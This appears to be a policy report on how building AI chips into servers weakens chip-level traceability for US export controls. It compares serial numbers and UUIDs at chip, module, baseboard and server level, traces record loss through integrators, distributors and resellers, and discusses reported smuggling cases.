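# Server integration and the loss of chip-level traceability

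## From chip to server: what is built and why tracing it matters

Chip-level traceability is the ability to determine where a particular AI chip is and who has held it. Interest in it comes mostly from export controls, which are government rules on which goods may go to which countries and buyers. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls, whose limits depend on the performance of the individual chip. But most buyers receive computers with the chips already inside, and most of the labels, invoices and inventories along the way describe the computer rather than the chip.

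An accelerator chip, or "chip" for short, is a packaged processor built for AI work. The best-known supplier is the US company NVIDIA. The industry calls NVIDIA's accelerator chips GPUs (graphics processing units) because the design was originally for drawing images on screens. This section follows one of them, an H100, from the factory to a data centre to show how chips are built into servers.

### From package to rack

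The H100 starts as a die, a piece of silicon cut from a larger wafer. NVIDIA designs the circuit, and other firms manufacture it. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as the makers of its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its suppliers of memory. Packaging joins the die and its memory on a common base. This report calls the resulting part an accelerator chip, and nobody normally takes it apart.

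A contract manufacturer then fixes the chip to a module, a small board that plugs into a larger one called the baseboard. The H100 version, which NVIDIA sells as the HGX H100, holds eight modules and four switch chips. The switches let any of the eight accelerator chips exchange data with any other at 900 gigabytes per second. The baseboard is heavy and expensive, and it cannot be used on its own because it has no storage and no general-purpose processor to run an operating system.

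Those come with the server, the complete computer. NVIDIA (2024) lists two Intel central processors, two terabytes of system memory, ten storage drives and ten high-speed network adapters for its own eight-chip server, the DGX H100, with a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts. All of these parts surround the one baseboard. The standing example in this report is a machine of this pattern, with one chassis, one baseboard, eight modules and eight accelerator chips. The H100 from the factory is now the fifth of the eight chips, hidden under a large heatsink inside a closed metal case.

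A server usually has eight accelerator chips, but the number can vary. NVIDIA's current HGX baseboards hold eight Rubin, Blackwell or Blackwell Ultra modules. In the A100 generation, which came before the H100, NVIDIA also sold a four-chip baseboard, and server makers could link two eight-chip boards so that sixteen chips worked together.

A rack-scale system is a cabinet of servers that the maker sells and the buyer runs as one machine. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 and its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, each hold 72 accelerator chips. The Vera Rubin system, which also holds 36 central processors, costs up to $8.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*.

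The number of GPUs in a server has depended on who was counting and when, because recent packages contain two dies each. When NVIDIA introduced the B300 baseboard, it counted dies and called the product "NVL16", as ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA HGX B300 NVL16 is Massively Different* explains. The company now lists the HGX B300 as a board with eight modules. NVIDIA also announced the Vera Rubin rack as "NVL144", then went back to counting packages, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* recounts. This halved the number in the name but not the hardware. The package is the sensible unit for tracing because it is the smallest part that anyone can remove, sell and use again.

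### Who owns the chip and who handles it

Custody is physical possession, and ownership is legal title. A company has custody of a chip while the chip is in its building or truck, though another company often owns it. A chain of custody is the sequence of holders, whether or not they ever owned the chip.

Possession and ownership are already split during manufacture. Contractors such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products, while NVIDIA carries unsold stock on its own books. In its 2026 fiscal year, NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments for H20 chips after a new licence requirement cut off the Chinese market. Title passes when NVIDIA sells to what it calls a direct customer, which may be a distributor, server maker, cloud company or AI developer.

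The direct customer is very often an integrator, a company such as Super Micro or Dell that builds accelerator chips or modules into servers. The division of labour has been fairly stable. As NVIDIA described it for the A100, NVIDIA supplies the baseboard, and its server partners choose the central processors, networking, storage, power supply, physical format and management system. The integrator then sells the machine under its own name, so on a Dell invoice each chip is a component of a Dell product. One such machine is Dell's PowerEdge XE9680, an eight-chip server listed among the new H100 machines in Digitalisation World's *NVIDIA H100 and Quantum-2 systems launched worldwide*.

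The integrator matters more for tracing than its contribution to the server suggests. Its workers have the open case and the baseboard in front of them, so it is the firm best placed to record which eight chips went into which chassis. A build record is a list, made at assembly, of the serial numbers of the parts in a given server.

The integrator's role may be shrinking in the newest machines. NVIDIA reportedly plans to supply the compute trays for its Vera Rubin racks fully assembled, with processors, memory, networking, power delivery and liquid cooling installed, according to Tom's Hardware. If that happens, NVIDIA would know which tray each chip sits in, which would remove one handover.

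After server integration, the hardware can reach end customers by several routes. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), some end customers buy directly from NVIDIA, some from server builders, and some through distributors and resellers. A few large distributors dominate distribution. They seldom sell directly to end customers and instead work through resellers, a much more scattered group of smaller firms around the world. Freight companies and warehouses hold the hardware along the way without owning it. The owner of a server may keep it in somebody else's data centre, and the people who run programs on it may neither own nor possess it.

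NVIDIA's accounts suggest that the first buyer and the end customer can be in different regions. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, where many server manufacturers are based, accounted for $42.3 billion of its revenue in fiscal 2026. NVIDIA estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from those customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. This estimate gives a better picture of where end customers are than the raw figure does, but it covers only revenue and cannot be used to locate individual chips.

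### Tracing a shipment, a server and a chip

A shipment is a set of boxes travelling under one set of transport documents. Tracing it means checking whether those boxes reached the consignee, the party named as the receiver. Once the boxes are in the right warehouse and someone has signed for them, there is no longer a shipment to trace.

Tracing a server means knowing where its chassis is and who has it, through years of resale, relocation and storage. In the standing example, this will usually locate the fifth chip too, but it assumes that the chassis still holds its original parts. If a technician replaces the fifth module after a fault and sends the old one away for repair, a perfect record of the server's location gives the correct location for seven of the original chips but not the fifth. Tracing the chip itself means following the old module to whoever has it next.

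So the three kinds of tracing agree on delivery day if the right parts were in the box, but they can disagree after that. An assurance that "the goods arrived" is about the shipment, but people easily take it to be about the chips.

Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a buyer or country that the export rules do not allow. It can happen without theft. A shipment can arrive as declared, and the whole server, its baseboard or a few modules can leave again the following month. The first seller may know nothing about it, and the law partly reflects this. Avellar and Grunewald note that NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Warning signs in a transaction oblige an exporter to ask questions, and it may not deliberately avoid learning the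 answers. Foreign resellers remain liable under US law for what they do with the goods, although their records can be hard to obtain.

### Why a government would want to find one chip

The US controls cover both the chips and the machines that contain them. According to NVIDIA's summary, the first restrictions, in August 2022, applied to the A100 and H100 chips and to any boards or systems incorporating them. Whether a product needs a licence depends on the chip's total processing performance, its "performance density", and how fast it exchanges data with memory and with other chips. A server that holds eight controlled chips alongside processors, fans and disks is therefore controlled too, though the exact classifications are more intricate. NVIDIA's list of products affected by the October 2023 update ranges from the A100 and H100 to the GB200 NVL72, which is a whole rack.

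It is not obvious why anyone would need to trace a particular chip, since one working H100 is as good as another. If the aim is to limit how much computing power a country has, a reliable total would seem to be enough, and compiling one doesn't require serial numbers.

The same chip model can be lawful in one data centre and unlawful in another. NVIDIA could sell the H20, for example, in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government imposed a licence requirement. In August 2025 the government granted licences for certain Chinese customers, which produced about $60 million in revenue. An H20 in a Chinese data centre today may therefore have arrived before the requirement, under a licence, or illegally. Establishing which requires that chip's history, because neither its model name nor a count of the chips in the room distinguishes the three cases.

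Tracing chips also helps investigators find where diversion occurred. If they can establish a diverted chip's chain of custody, they learn which sale it came from and can look at the other goods in that sale. If they find only a surplus of chips in the wrong country, they know that diversion took place but little about where. Inspectors at the authorised site would also have to accept any eight chips if they had no record of which ones should be there. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, they need that record to confirm that the right chips are present.

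Avellar and Grunewald consider a full paper trail for every chip infeasible, given the number of intermediaries and jurisdictions, and propose tracing a random sample from manufacturer to final facility. They rate the effectiveness of this check as low because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. Sampling costs much less than tracing every chip, but someone must still be able to connect a sampled chip, such as the fifth one in the example, to the papers for the server it shipped in.

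### A rule about chips, a count of servers

That connection is the central difficulty. The legal threshold applies to the chip, but people count, label, pack and inspect the server, and even careful writers conflate the two.

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged a group of people with illegally exporting AI servers to China. Some press reports of these allegations confused the servers with the chips inside them. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story, correctly explains that AI servers house the chips. But its next paragraph attributes to prosecutors the statement that the servers "were graphics processing units" known as B300. It then counts servers again: 74 that reached China and 56 that did not. Four days later Evertiq's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) also equated servers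 with GPUs, for readers in the electronics trade. Other outlets distinguished the two. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) described servers "equipped with advanced Nvidia chips", and Stan (2026) gave the number of servers in the headline, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*.

The slip is easy to make because "B300" is the name of a chip and also part of the name of the eight-module baseboard, and people use it for any server built around either. But it changes the size of the case. Read literally, 130 graphics processing units are 130 chips. If the machines were standard eight-chip servers, they contained 1,040 chips, or 2,080 dies. The AP story doesn't give a chip count, so any estimate depends on an assumption about what each machine contained.

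The same ambiguity can affect safeguards. According to the prosecutors' document, as reported by ABC News, company staff must check a client on site if it buys more than eight high-end AI servers. If each server has eight accelerator chips, a customer could buy 64 chips without triggering the check, and a ninth server would bring the total to 72. Someone who took "servers" to mean GPUs would apply the check at nine chips, one more than a single server holds. A single NVL72 rack also contains 72 chips, so a threshold expressed in servers needs a rule for how many servers a rack counts as.

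## The identifiers that chips, modules, baseboards and servers carry

Linking a chip to its server's paperwork requires a number that appears both on the hardware and in a record. An eight-chip server carries many numbers, but most of them identify the board beneath a chip, the position of that board, or the whole machine rather than the chip itself.

A serial number identifies a single unit, while a part number identifies a design that many units share. The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's program for monitoring its GPUs, lists part numbers for the board, the GPU and the field-replaceable unit (FRU), which is the assembly a technician swaps in a repair. An inspector can use these to learn what kind of product is in the machine, but not which of many thousands of identical units it is.

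Manufacturers can print a number on a label, mark it on a chip package, write it to a small memory on a circuit board, or set it in the silicon with fuses, tiny links that factory equipment can blow. Anyone can read a label or package marking with the power off if nothing covers it. Reading a number from memory or fuses takes electricity and the right software, but doesn't require opening the server. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, but labels come off and much of the memory on circuit boards can be rewritten.

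### The chip

Chip makers usually mark the package with a product code and a production lot code. To read the marking on the fifth H100 in the standing example, a technician would have to shut down the server, open the case and take off the heatsink. Many chips also share the same lot code, so the marking is of little use in a routine inspection.

The number that comes closest to identifying the chip is electronic. Every NVIDIA GPU has a UUID (universally unique identifier), which NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a reference for the software library behind nvidia-smi, describes as a globally unique and immutable string of hexadecimal digits in five parts. The UUID does not match anything printed on the board, so an inspector cannot find it by looking, and it won't be on a packing list unless somebody copied it there from an electronic reading. GPUs since the Pascal generation of 2016 also have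 a Per Device Identifier, a 64-bit number that NVIDIA describes as unique to the GPU.

It is harder to establish whether the UUID belongs to the silicon or to the board around it. NVIDIA associates the UUID with the device and treats it as an addition to the board's serial number, which suggests that it belongs to the silicon. But NVIDIA's definition covers only how the number behaves, not where it is stored. If someone moved the package to another board, a UUID stored in fuses would move with it, while one stored in the board's memory would stay behind. The difference has no effect as long as the chip and module stay together.

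An administrator can read the UUID with nvidia-smi only if the server is running, the NVIDIA driver is loaded and the GPU responds. The library returns an error if the GPU has "fallen off the bus", meaning that the rest of the computer can no longer reach it. Failed chips are also the most likely to leave the server for repair. If nobody recorded a chip's UUID while it worked, the label on the module may be the only way left to identify it.

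Counting chips by UUID can also give the wrong total. Administrators can divide some GPUs into smaller virtual ones, up to seven on an H100, and each of these has a UUID that lasts only as long as the division does. An inventory that counted these UUIDs along with those of the physical GPUs would show more chips than the machine contains.

A UUID displayed by software does not by itself prove a device's identity. Recent data-centre chips also support attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key.

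### The module

The module's serial number is the most useful identifier for linking hardware to paperwork, because it appears both on a tag attached to the board and in software. Someone looking at the hardware and someone looking at a screen can therefore confirm that they mean the same part. The number can be up to 29 characters long.

Strictly speaking, the serial number identifies the board. NVIDIA warns that GPUs on the same board might share a serial number, so it recommends that administrators use other identifiers to pick out a single GPU. In the running example, each module carries one chip, so the eight module serial numbers can identify the eight chips as long as the modules stay intact.

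The same manual calls the serial number "immutable", but it is probably not as permanent as a number stored in fuses. The software can display a serial number only on products that have an infoROM, a small persistent store on the GPU's board, which suggests that the number is stored there. The infoROM is rewritable flash memory, and NVIDIA's library includes a function that checks it for corruption, so it's safer to read "immutable" as a description of normal use than as a physical guarantee. The infoROM also records the total time the GPU has spent with its driver loaded. This doesn't identify a module, but it could show that one sold as new has already been used.

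Not every NVIDIA product displays a serial number. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user reported that GeForce boards, the consumer line, showed "N/A" in all the readings they had found online. The user guessed that serial numbers would be unreliable on these boards because many companies make them and NVIDIA would have to coordinate the numbering. This observation is informal, but it suggests that a method designed for data-centre modules may not work on every GPU.

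Software also displays several values that are easy to mistake for permanent identifiers. A GPU's index can change when the machine restarts, and its PCI address, which locates it on the server's internal connections, can change when someone adds or moves a card. The driver assigns the "board ID", which is not a serial number despite its name. The "module ID" gives a GPU's place within the machine, so a replacement for the fifth module would presumably have the same ID as the original. On Blackwell and later chips, an administrator can also give a GPU a name, which disappears at the next reset. A log that contained only these values would be useless for tracing a GPU.

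### The baseboard

A baseboard normally has its own serial number and part number, recorded on a label inside the case and in a small memory that the server's management system can read. Both numbers stay the same whichever modules are plugged in.

The baseboard matters for records mainly because it is the unit that server makers order. The Lenovo Press guide to the H200, the H100's successor, lists an eight-GPU board under one feature code, C1HM. That code covers all eight GPUs and the connections between them, and customers can get the board only as part of a server that Lenovo configures to order. A single order line for one C1HM therefore represents eight controlled chips. The H200 also comes as a separate card that plugs into an ordinary expansion slot, and the part number for that version refers to one card with one GPU.

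Someone who has only the baseboard's serial number cannot identify the eight modules on it without an up-to-date list, made at the factory or by the integrator.

### The server and the rack

The integrator assigns the server's serial number, prints it on a label on the chassis and writes it into the firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware. The server's management controller, a small separate computer that stays on whenever the power cables are connected, can usually read the number too. This lets a technician with network access get it without switching on the server or touching it.

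Lenovo Press' *Lenovo ThinkSystem SR675 V3 Server* illustrates what is available at the server level. The machine it describes holds up to eight GPUs and has a management controller with its own network port. A pull-out tab on the front shows the network details needed to reach the controller. The controller logs component replacements. Customers can also ask the factory to record a snapshot of the hardware, after which the controller can log unexpected component changes or prevent the server from starting.

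The serial number stored in a server's firmware can be changed. Lenovo's setup program can update the machine's "vital product data" (VPD), which normally includes its type and serial number. Technicians legitimately need this when they replace a faulty main board, because the new board has to take on the old server's identity. But it also means that an ordinary mistake can leave the label and the firmware with different serial numbers, and that neither is proof of what the factory shipped. Labels are even weaker evidence, and US prosecutors allege that smugglers put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers.

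A server commonly has its own UUID too. NVIDIA's *Chassis Information and Inventory Commands* includes a sample display from a network switch that lists a "system UUID" with the switch's serial number, part number and network address. Servers follow much the same pattern. A "UUID" column in an inventory could therefore refer to eight GPUs or to the single server that contains them, and the format alone may not show which.

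NVIDIA introduced something closer to a built-in link between chip and enclosure with Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Software can query a GPU for platform information in the format *nvmlPlatformInfo_v2_t*, which includes the serial number of the chassis containing the GPU, the slot, the tray and the GPU's position. An H100 does not provide this information.

It's not entirely clear what "chassis" means here. The corresponding field in NVIDIA's older format, *nvmlPlatformInfo_v1_t*, holds an identifier for the rack, and on Blackwell both values are 13 bytes long. This suggests that NVIDIA renamed the field and that, at least in a rack-scale system, the "chassis" is the whole rack. All 72 chips in a GB200 NVL72 would then return the same chassis serial number, and only the slot, tray and position would distinguish them. The information also describes the chip's surroundings at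 the time of the query, so a chip moved to another rack would presumably return the new rack's number and not the old one.

### Comparing the identifiers

The table sets these identifiers side by side. The last column assumes that the firms named kept their records.

| Level | Identifier | Visibility | Permanence | Who can match it to a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Package marking | Power off, lid open, heatsink removed | Lasting in normal use | NVIDIA, probably only to a production lot |
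| Chip | GPU UUID and Per Device Identifier | Power on, lid closed; not on any label | NVIDIA describes the UUID as immutable | NVIDIA, or an integrator that read it during testing |
| Module | Serial number | On a tag with the lid open, or in software with the power on | NVIDIA describes the number as immutable; the tag can come off | NVIDIA, or an integrator with a build record |
| Module | Module ID and PCI address | Power on, lid closed | Depends on position | Nobody |
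| Baseboard | Serial number | On a label with the lid open, or through the management system | Stays with the board when modules change | NVIDIA and its direct customer |
| Server | Serial number | On the outside with the power off, or through the management controller | Label and firmware copy can both change | Integrator, resellers and buyer |
| Server or rack | Chassis serial number in GPU software, Blackwell and later | Power on, lid closed | Depends on where the chip is | Maker of the server or rack |

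The numbers that are easiest to see are the least informative about chips. Anyone in a warehouse can read the server's serial number, which is also the number most likely to be on an invoice. The UUID comes closest to identifying the chip, but ordinary tools can read it only on a working machine, and the companies that handle the server in transit have no reason to know it. The module's serial number is a reasonable compromise, but reading it requires opening the case or switching on the server.

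This affects proposals to register chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists an international AI chip registry as a possible policy. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that such a registry might record a unique identifier for each chip, such as a serial number, along with the company that bought it and the place or country where it is in use. For NVIDIA's products, the serial number would in practice be the board's, so the registry would list modules, and it would work as a list of chips only while each package stayed on its original board. Using UUIDs would tie entries more closely to the silicon, but inspectors could no longer check an entry against a label.

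IAPS compares location checks on chips with the system for mobile phones. Every phone has a unique number, the IMEI, which it transmits when it registers with a network, and the network can refuse service to a phone reported stolen. A phone is of little use without a network, so its IMEI regularly reaches an outside party who can look it up. A GPU's UUID may never reach one, since a server can train AI models for years in a private data centre without its owner disclosing any UUIDs.

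Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors visit data centres and physically check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. For this, the inspectors need module serial numbers, not just the chassis labels they can read by walking along the racks. The operator therefore has to either take servers out of service and open them, or let the inspectors rely on software running on the operator's own machines.

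### The numbers in one eight-chip server

Leaving out part numbers, positions and package markings, the server in the standing example has the following identifiers:

- one server serial number and one system UUID
- one baseboard serial number
- eight module serial numbers
- eight GPU UUIDs
- eight Per Device Identifiers

That makes 27 numbers, 24 of which belong to particular modules or chips. Only the server's serial number is on the outside of the case.

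Suppose the label on the chassis reads S-100, the fifth module's serial number is M-5 and its chip's UUID is U-5. The integrator chose S-100 from its own series, separate from NVIDIA's numbers, so neither company's identifiers can be calculated from the other's. Matching S-100 to M-5 requires the integrator's build record, and matching M-5 to U-5 requires either NVIDIA's records or a reading taken while the machine was running. If either link is missing, a buyer with the invoice for S-100 knows that they bought eight H100s but cannot identify the individual chips.

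Now the fifth module fails, and a technician replaces it with M-9, whose chip has the UUID U-9. Three of the 27 numbers change: the module's serial number, the UUID and the Per Device Identifier. The label still reads S-100, the baseboard is the same, and the software still counts eight GPUs. An inspector who compares the chassis label with the invoice will find that they match. Comparing the eight module serial numbers with the original list would show that M-5 is missing, but without that list nothing would look wrong, because all eight numbers are genuine.

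The server is hardest to check in transit. While it is in a sealed crate, none of its 24 module and chip numbers can be read. Opening the case exposes the module tags, but reading the UUIDs normally requires running the server, which few warehouses are equipped to do.

### One server model, different chips

The serial number on the case doesn't identify the chips, and the model name often doesn't indicate even their type, because server makers design one chassis for many uses. The power supplies, fans and expansion slots of a large server suit a range of accelerators, and offering one machine with options is cheaper than offering a separate machine for each GPU.

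Lenovo uses the name "ThinkSystem SR675 V3" for servers with different types and numbers of chips, so the name doesn't identify either. According to Lenovo Press, the server comes in three basic layouts: four NVIDIA modules on a shared board, four large cards, or eight large cards. The two card layouts also accept smaller cards, and AMD accelerators are among the options. One ready-made version for Mexico has a single NVIDIA L40S card.

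Servers with the same name can also differ in export status. Lenovo sells certain base models with "for AI" in their description, and only these support what it calls "Controlled GPUs". It limits the markets and customers that can buy them, in line with US export classifications. The other base models do not support high-performance GPUs. The product codes can differ by a single character. Among the general-purpose models with a three-year warranty, 7D9RCTO1WW is "for AI" and 7D9RCTO2WW is not. The first four characters, 7D9R, are the machine type, which indicates the length of the warranty. A shipping document that described the goods as "SR675 V3, type 7D9R" would be accurate for both models.

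The full code is more helpful, and a customs officer who knew Lenovo's system could use it to pick out shipments to inspect more closely. But it records only which options Lenovo offered for that base model at the time of the order, not which GPUs the customer chose or what is in the machine two years later.

Other servers have a fixed number of chips but not a fixed type. StorageReview lists Lenovo's SR685a V3 with eight AMD MI300X accelerators, eight NVIDIA H100s or eight NVIDIA H200s. An investigator could count the chips from the model name, but would have to find out which option the buyer chose to know whether AMD's or NVIDIA's records, identifiers and software apply.

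Lenovo attaches the export label to the GPU option itself. Lenovo Press marks the H200 boards as controlled and describes the A10, a much less powerful NVIDIA card, as unrestricted and available in all markets. The distinction between GPUs can be small. Lenovo once offered the NVIDIA H800 in China, Hong Kong and Macau, where it did not offer the H100. According to Lenovo Press, the two differ only in the speed of the links between chips and in performance in FP64, a high-precision arithmetic used mostly in scientific computing. Lenovo withdrew the H800 at the end of October 2023, the month the United States updated its rules. As with the H20, an investigator who finds an H800 in China today would need its sale date to judge whether the export was lawful.

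## What happens to chip records when a server is built and sold

When a chip is inside a server, several companies each hold part of the records an investigator needs to find its sale date. Suppose that S-100, the server in the standing example, is one of 20 that a data-centre company orders from a reseller. The reseller orders them from a distributor, and the distributor orders them from an integrator, which buys the 20 baseboards, carrying 160 modules in total, from NVIDIA. The steps below describe ordinary trade practice, though companies' systems differ.

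### From NVIDIA to the integrator

NVIDIA's shipping record lists the customer, delivery address, part number and quantity. For boards this expensive, it would normally also include serial numbers, because NVIDIA has to recognise its own products in warranty returns. NVIDIA can also use factory test data to match M-5, the fifth module, to U-5, the UUID of its chip. But it can't match either number to S-100, because the integrator hasn't built S-100 yet.

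The customer's address is a poor guide to where the chips will go. In filings quoted by the investment blog waterboystocks, NVIDIA says customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing, while the products almost always ship elsewhere. NVIDIA used to report revenue by billing location and now reports it by the location of the customer's headquarters, which describes its customers better but still doesn't show where the chips are installed.

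At the integrator's warehouse, staff compare the delivery with the order. If the modules arrive already fitted to their baseboards, each board counts as one item with one label, and the clerk may scan only that label. The serial numbers of the eight modules then enter the integrator's system only if NVIDIA sends them in a data file or someone reads them later.

### The build record

The best time to read the identifiers is during assembly and testing. A worker scans the label on the chassis and then the labels on the parts that go into it, and the factory's software files the scans under the server's serial number. The finished server then runs under load for hours or days, and the test program can read all eight module serial numbers and UUIDs without anyone opening the server. A thorough build record for S-100 would therefore contain the baseboard's serial number, the eight module serial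 numbers and probably the eight UUIDs, along with the test date.

A build record identifies the individual parts in one server, and people can easily mistake a configuration list for one. The build record for S-100 lists M-5 and the seven other modules in that machine. Its configuration list shows one eight-GPU H100 board, as do those of the other 19 servers in the order. Some integrators may record only the baseboard's serial number, in which case NVIDIA would have to supply the numbers of the eight modules it fitted to that board.

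The integrator and NVIDIA number their products independently, so an investigator who has S-100 needs the build record to find M-5. The record is at least as useful when M-5 turns up on its own in a workshop or warehouse and the investigator wants to know which server it came from and who bought that server.

Without the record, NVIDIA could still report that M-5 was in a certain delivery to the integrator. But if the integrator used that delivery to build 200 servers for ten customers, any of the ten could have received M-5, and nothing in NVIDIA's files would help identify which one. The integrator's invoices would show how many servers each customer bought but not which modules were in them.

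Build records normally stay at the factory. Most customers don't ask for them, and each integrator designs its records for its own production line, so another company's software may not be able to read them. They can also contain information an integrator would rather keep private, such as its suppliers, test results and part failure rates. Lenovo's optional factory snapshot, which the server's management controller uses to detect changed parts, is a partial exception because it travels with the machine. But it's meant for the owner, and an outside investigator would need the owner's cooperation to see it.

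### From the integrator to the buyer

The integrator's invoice lists 20 servers by model and price. The packing list describes the crates and often gives each chassis's serial number, which the buyer will need for warranty claims. There is no similar reason to list the servers' 160 module serial numbers, which a warehouse clerk would not use. The records passed to the distributor therefore include S-100 but not M-5 or U-5. The exporter uses the same invoice for its official filings.

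The distributor books the crates into stock under its own product code. It will probably scan the chassis numbers for theft and warranty claims, but it has no reason to open a crate, so the module numbers inside tend not to be passed on to the buyer. The distributor knows which reseller bought the servers, and the reseller knows its own customer. Both tend to keep their customers' names from their suppliers, who could otherwise sell to those customers directly next time. Some manufacturers require sales reports from their distributors, which can identify the buyer in one resale but not necessarily in the next.

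A reseller may be a small firm that keeps its accounts in spreadsheets. Its invoice might describe S-100 as "AI server with 8 × H100" and leave out the serial number. If it splits the 20 servers among three buyers, its own files may be the only record of who received S-100.

The last record is the buyer's asset register, a list of equipment that a company keeps for accounting, insurance and maintenance. It usually records a server as one asset, with one purchase price and one location. Once S-100 is running, the buyer's monitoring software can read the module serial numbers and UUIDs, possibly the first time anyone has recorded them since the factory. But the buyer holds this record, and the buyer is the party an inspector wants to check.

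The owner's asset register can also take a while to compile. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips often stay in their boxes at data centres for weeks or months (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Until somebody unpacks the machines, the register can contain only what was on the crate or the invoice. Some owners may not have a complete register even after that. One company at the centre of the investigations in Malaysia and Singapore has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

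### A serial number that led back to a sale

A case from November 2026 shows how much an integrator can trace with its sales records alone. Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 Blackwell chips, built by the Taiwanese integrator Gigabyte, was in a data centre in Shanghai. Bloomberg had found serial numbers in Chinese documents, and Gigabyte matched them to a sale to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it didn't know how the hardware had reached China.

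The records at the two ends of the chain agreed, but the part in between was missing. Tracing was also simpler because the system was apparently still intact. TechSpot describes Bloomberg as identifying "the chips" by serial number, but in both TechSpot's account and AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), Gigabyte traced the serial numbers of servers. For that it needed only a list of which server went to which customer. If some of the 72 chips had turned up separately, with only their module numbers to identify them, Gigabyte would have needed its build records as well.

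The serial numbers may have been recorded in China because of a loan. One Chinese financing record describes a rack with 72 chips as security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026), and another lists a server at the same site and names Gigabyte. A lender wants to know exactly which machine it could seize, so the borrower has a reason to describe its equipment carefully. An owner who pays cash would leave no such record.

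### How many hands a server passes through

Many orders take a shorter route than S-100 does. Large cloud companies often buy servers straight from the contract manufacturers that build them, an arrangement called "ODM direct" (for "original design manufacturer"). These sales came to $66.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 59.4% of a world server market of $112.4 billion, according to The Machine Behind AI, an online guide to the industry. Machines with GPUs made up more than half of the total revenue. Because the figures cover all servers, the direct share for AI servers alone could be higher or lower.

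Direct sales are the easiest to trace because the chips change hands only once or twice. A cloud company that runs hundreds of thousands of chips also needs its own list of them for maintenance, and it has little reason to resell new hardware.

The other $45.6 billion went mostly to companies that sell servers under their own names, such as Dell, Super Micro and Lenovo. Lenovo's infrastructure division, which supplies NVIDIA chips among many other products, had revenue of $17.7 billion in 2025, according to The Wire China. Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as the main distributors. Sales by the resellers beyond them are hard to add up because those resellers are so scattered.

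A direct sale by an integrator can still hide the real customer. The Wire China calculates that a single front company accounted for 5% of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025. That company and a Super Micro executive allegedly smuggled chips to China together. In a separate case, federal investigators alleged that a Texas businessman bought thousands of NVIDIA chips from Lenovo through a shell company in Houston. The court documents contain no sign that Lenovo took part. Lenovo's sales record would presumably have shown a customer in Texas, and it could have been accurate.

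Other reported sales went through firms that an integrator would hardly consider part of its market. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 eight-chip H100 servers from a broker in Malaysia for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Nover's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* reports that a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai sold more than 1,000 Dell servers with H100s to Russian companies between April and August 2024. Dell's factory records for those servers could have been complete without including the sales to Russia.

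### Who can obtain a build record

NVIDIA could require build records from integrators as a condition of sale, and a large buyer could do the same. A small customer at the end of a chain of resellers has much less influence. It may have no contract with the integrator, only a warranty.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS has the legal power to review the licence, invoice, purchase order and end-user statement for an export. It may also compare these documents with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving reports and inventory logs. They add that it's unclear how systematically BIS does either.

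The power to inspect records does not oblige anyone to create them. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules for exports do not require inventory logs. A build record is likewise an internal list, made for the factory's purposes, so an integrator could probably discard it, or never make it, without breaking those rules. Data Center Validated End Users, operators that BIS has approved in advance, do have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Even these logs would identify chips only if the operator recorded module numbers, not just servers.

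US prosecutors can subpoena an American integrator's factory data, whether or not export rules require the integrator to keep it. They generally need a foreign government's help to get data from an integrator in that country, and Avellar and Grunewald think that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal agreements between countries. In the Shanghai case, Gigabyte searched its records after a news report. It said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it, but that it would cooperate if new evidence emerged. The most informative trace in any of these cases was therefore voluntary, and Gigabyte alone decided how much of the result to publish.

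Congress can also ask for records. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, announced that he would demand that NVIDIA preserve all its documents, records and correspondence on the matter (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This may protect NVIDIA's shipping records and its letters to integrators, but it can't produce build records that NVIDIA never received.

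### What warranty and support records add

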